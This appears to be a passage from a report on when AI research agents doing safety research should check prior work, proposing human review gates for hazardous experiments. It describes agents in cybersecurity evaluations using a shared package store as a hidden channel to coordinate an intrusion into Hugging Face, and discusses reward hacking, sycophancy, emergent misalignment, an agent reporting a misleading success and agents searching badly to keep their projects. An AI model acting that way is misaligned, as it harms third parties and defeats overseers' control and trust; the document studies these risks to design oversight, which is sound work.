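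Asaria and colleagues built a system in which a few hundred lead agents compete for a shared pool of computing time. A person announces a topic and a budget, the lead agents write proposals, and three model judges score each proposal before any experiment runs. One judge assesses whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth the resources, and the third whether the risk is worth taking. None is specifically assigned to check whether someone has already done the work. Adding a judge for that would be simple, and the check would come at a good point, after the agent has a definite plan and before it uses much computing time.

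Searching for prior work on every proposal could also become expensive in this system. One small call for proposals attracted nearly a hundred, because writing one takes an agent almost no effort. At $10 per search, checking them all would cost about $1,000, while checking only the ten that judges rated best would cost $100. But judges may pick a copied idea over an original one, since somebody has already shown that the copied idea works.

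In this design, a lead agent that decides against a project can write a document explaining why, and the system keeps it. This feature would be worth copying in any of these rules, because later agents could read why somebody chose not to run an experiment, which published papers rarely explain.

### Reasons special to safety research

Safety researchers sometimes run experiments that could cause harm, such as training a model to deceive people or testing whether agents can break into computers. For these experiments, the cost of computing is a poor guide to whether checking prior work is worthwhile.

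Suppose an experiment costs $50 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 million of damage through a problem that earlier researchers have described. If an agent has a 40% chance of finding and understanding that description, a search prevents $400 of damage on average (0.001 × 0.4 × $1,000,000). These values are also invented, but under them a $10 search is well worth its price, even though the experiment is far below the $143 threshold. A false warning would at worst cost the agent a $50 experiment.

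The damage can be hard to foresee without a description of an earlier incident. Asaria and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident involving roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. The agents discovered that they could pass messages through a shared store of software packages, and they used it to coordinate an intrusion into Hugging Face. A researcher planning a similar evaluation might not think of a package store as a way for agents to communicate, but anyone who had read about the incident would isolate the store before starting.

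Some actions in safety research are also impossible to undo. A developer can delete a badly trained model, but can't recall it once people have downloaded it. The same goes for a published method of getting around a model's safeguards. A check before release should therefore be compulsory even when the research itself cost almost nothing, and a person should see the result.

#### When a fix causes another problem

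A mitigation can reduce one kind of bad behaviour and worsen another. An agent that measures only the behaviour it is trying to fix will miss this side effect, so it depends on earlier researchers having looked for it.

Consistency training is a good example. It trains a model to respond the same way to different versions of a request, for instance with and without a hint about what the user believes. The method needs little human labelling because the model supplies its own target answers. However, a model can be consistently wrong. If it already flatters users without a hint, training it to answer the same way with a hint will reinforce the flattery.

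Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven versions of consistency training on open models that they had first trained to misbehave. The training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a score) in 63% of 175 runs. It reduced emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples leads to much broader bad behaviour, in 72% of 160 runs. But it reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs, and usually made it worse. One version cut reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 19.

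An agent trying to reduce reward hacking could easily choose that version and report a success. If it had read this paper, it would know to also measure sycophancy. That is a small burden compared with discovering the problem after other developers have adopted the method.

Chen and colleagues changed an experiment because of Africa and Mani's result, which they cited as evidence that fixing one failure can worsen another. They had Claude Sonnet 5 address all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 together, and rejected any solution that made one significantly worse. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best solution scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

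Such a gate catches only the side effects it measures, and only when they are large enough. On all ten problems in Chen and colleagues' main runs, the winning method lowered the model's score for following instructions. Every drop passed the side-effect test because the test had too few questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. An agent that had read about a particular side effect could ask for a larger test of it.

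The literature on a mitigation can also change quickly. Africa and Mani published their results in June 2026. By October, a follow-up, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), had examined whether models trained this way learn which hints to ignore or simply ignore hints in general. A survey from the previous spring would contain neither paper. If a developer intends to use a mitigation on a deployed model, somebody should search again just before the final training run.

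### Leaving cheap experiments free

Most of an agent's experiments are neither hazardous nor expensive. If an agent can test an idea in five minutes and discard the result, repeating published work wastes a few dollars at most and produces a result that applies directly to the agent's own model and data.

Medicine's strictness doesn't transfer to experiments like these. The median trial in Jones and colleagues' sample planned to enrol 583 people, and nobody can return their time or undo an injury. A trial also takes years, so a few weeks of review hardly delay it. A ten-minute search before a five-minute training run would triple the time needed for each result.

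There is also a scientific reason not to require a search at this stage. If agents all read the same papers first, that may narrow what they try, and a compulsory search before every small test would make this more likely. An agent that explores for an hour before searching has some results of its own to compare with the literature.

The exemption needs two limits. Cheap experiments add up, so an agent that has spent $200 on one question should search before it spends more, even if no single run cost over $5. Publishing a result may also do harm even if running the experiment did not, so an agent that claims a new result needs to check whether it is new, whatever the experiment cost.

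### Why no rule should require obedience

An agent that must follow prior findings can't make an exception when a finding doesn't apply to its model. Africa and Mani found that consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the base versions of two Llama models, but had almost no net effect in the instruction-tuned versions. An agent that had to follow the paper's main finding would avoid the method for both kinds of model, while one that could use its judgment might try it on an instruction-tuned model and measure sycophancy before and after.

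Irpan and colleagues had earlier reported the opposite result for the same method, finding that consistency training reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that the results differ because the models in the earlier study mostly gave honest answers to begin with. An agent can't follow both papers, so it has to work out which of the two situations resembles its own.

Medicine has had similar reversals. Kim and Hasford describe a survey of analyses that combined trials in order of publication. Later trials challenged early results that had looked favourable in four of these analyses and unfavourable in two. If everyone had been required to accept the first answer, nobody would have run the trials that corrected it.

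Requiring the agent to obey what it finds would also make the check less valuable. In the first example, a search misleads the agent 5% of the time. If the agent had to follow weak papers as well as strong ones, that figure could easily reach 12%, and the search would then not be worth doing for a project of any size. The requirement would also give an agent that wants to continue its project a reason to search badly, because finding a related paper would mean losing the project.

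If an agent finds that somebody has already run its experiment, the rule should instead require it to give a reason for going ahead. It can say that it wants to replicate the result, that its model differs in some specific way, or that the earlier study was too small. Someone can later judge whether the reason was good.

If a search turns up a credible report that a similar experiment injured someone, let agents out of their test environment or made a model more dangerous, the experiment should be blocked until a person has read the report. An agent with a project to finish is badly placed to decide that such a warning doesn't apply. The person may still let the experiment go ahead, perhaps with better isolation or a smaller model.
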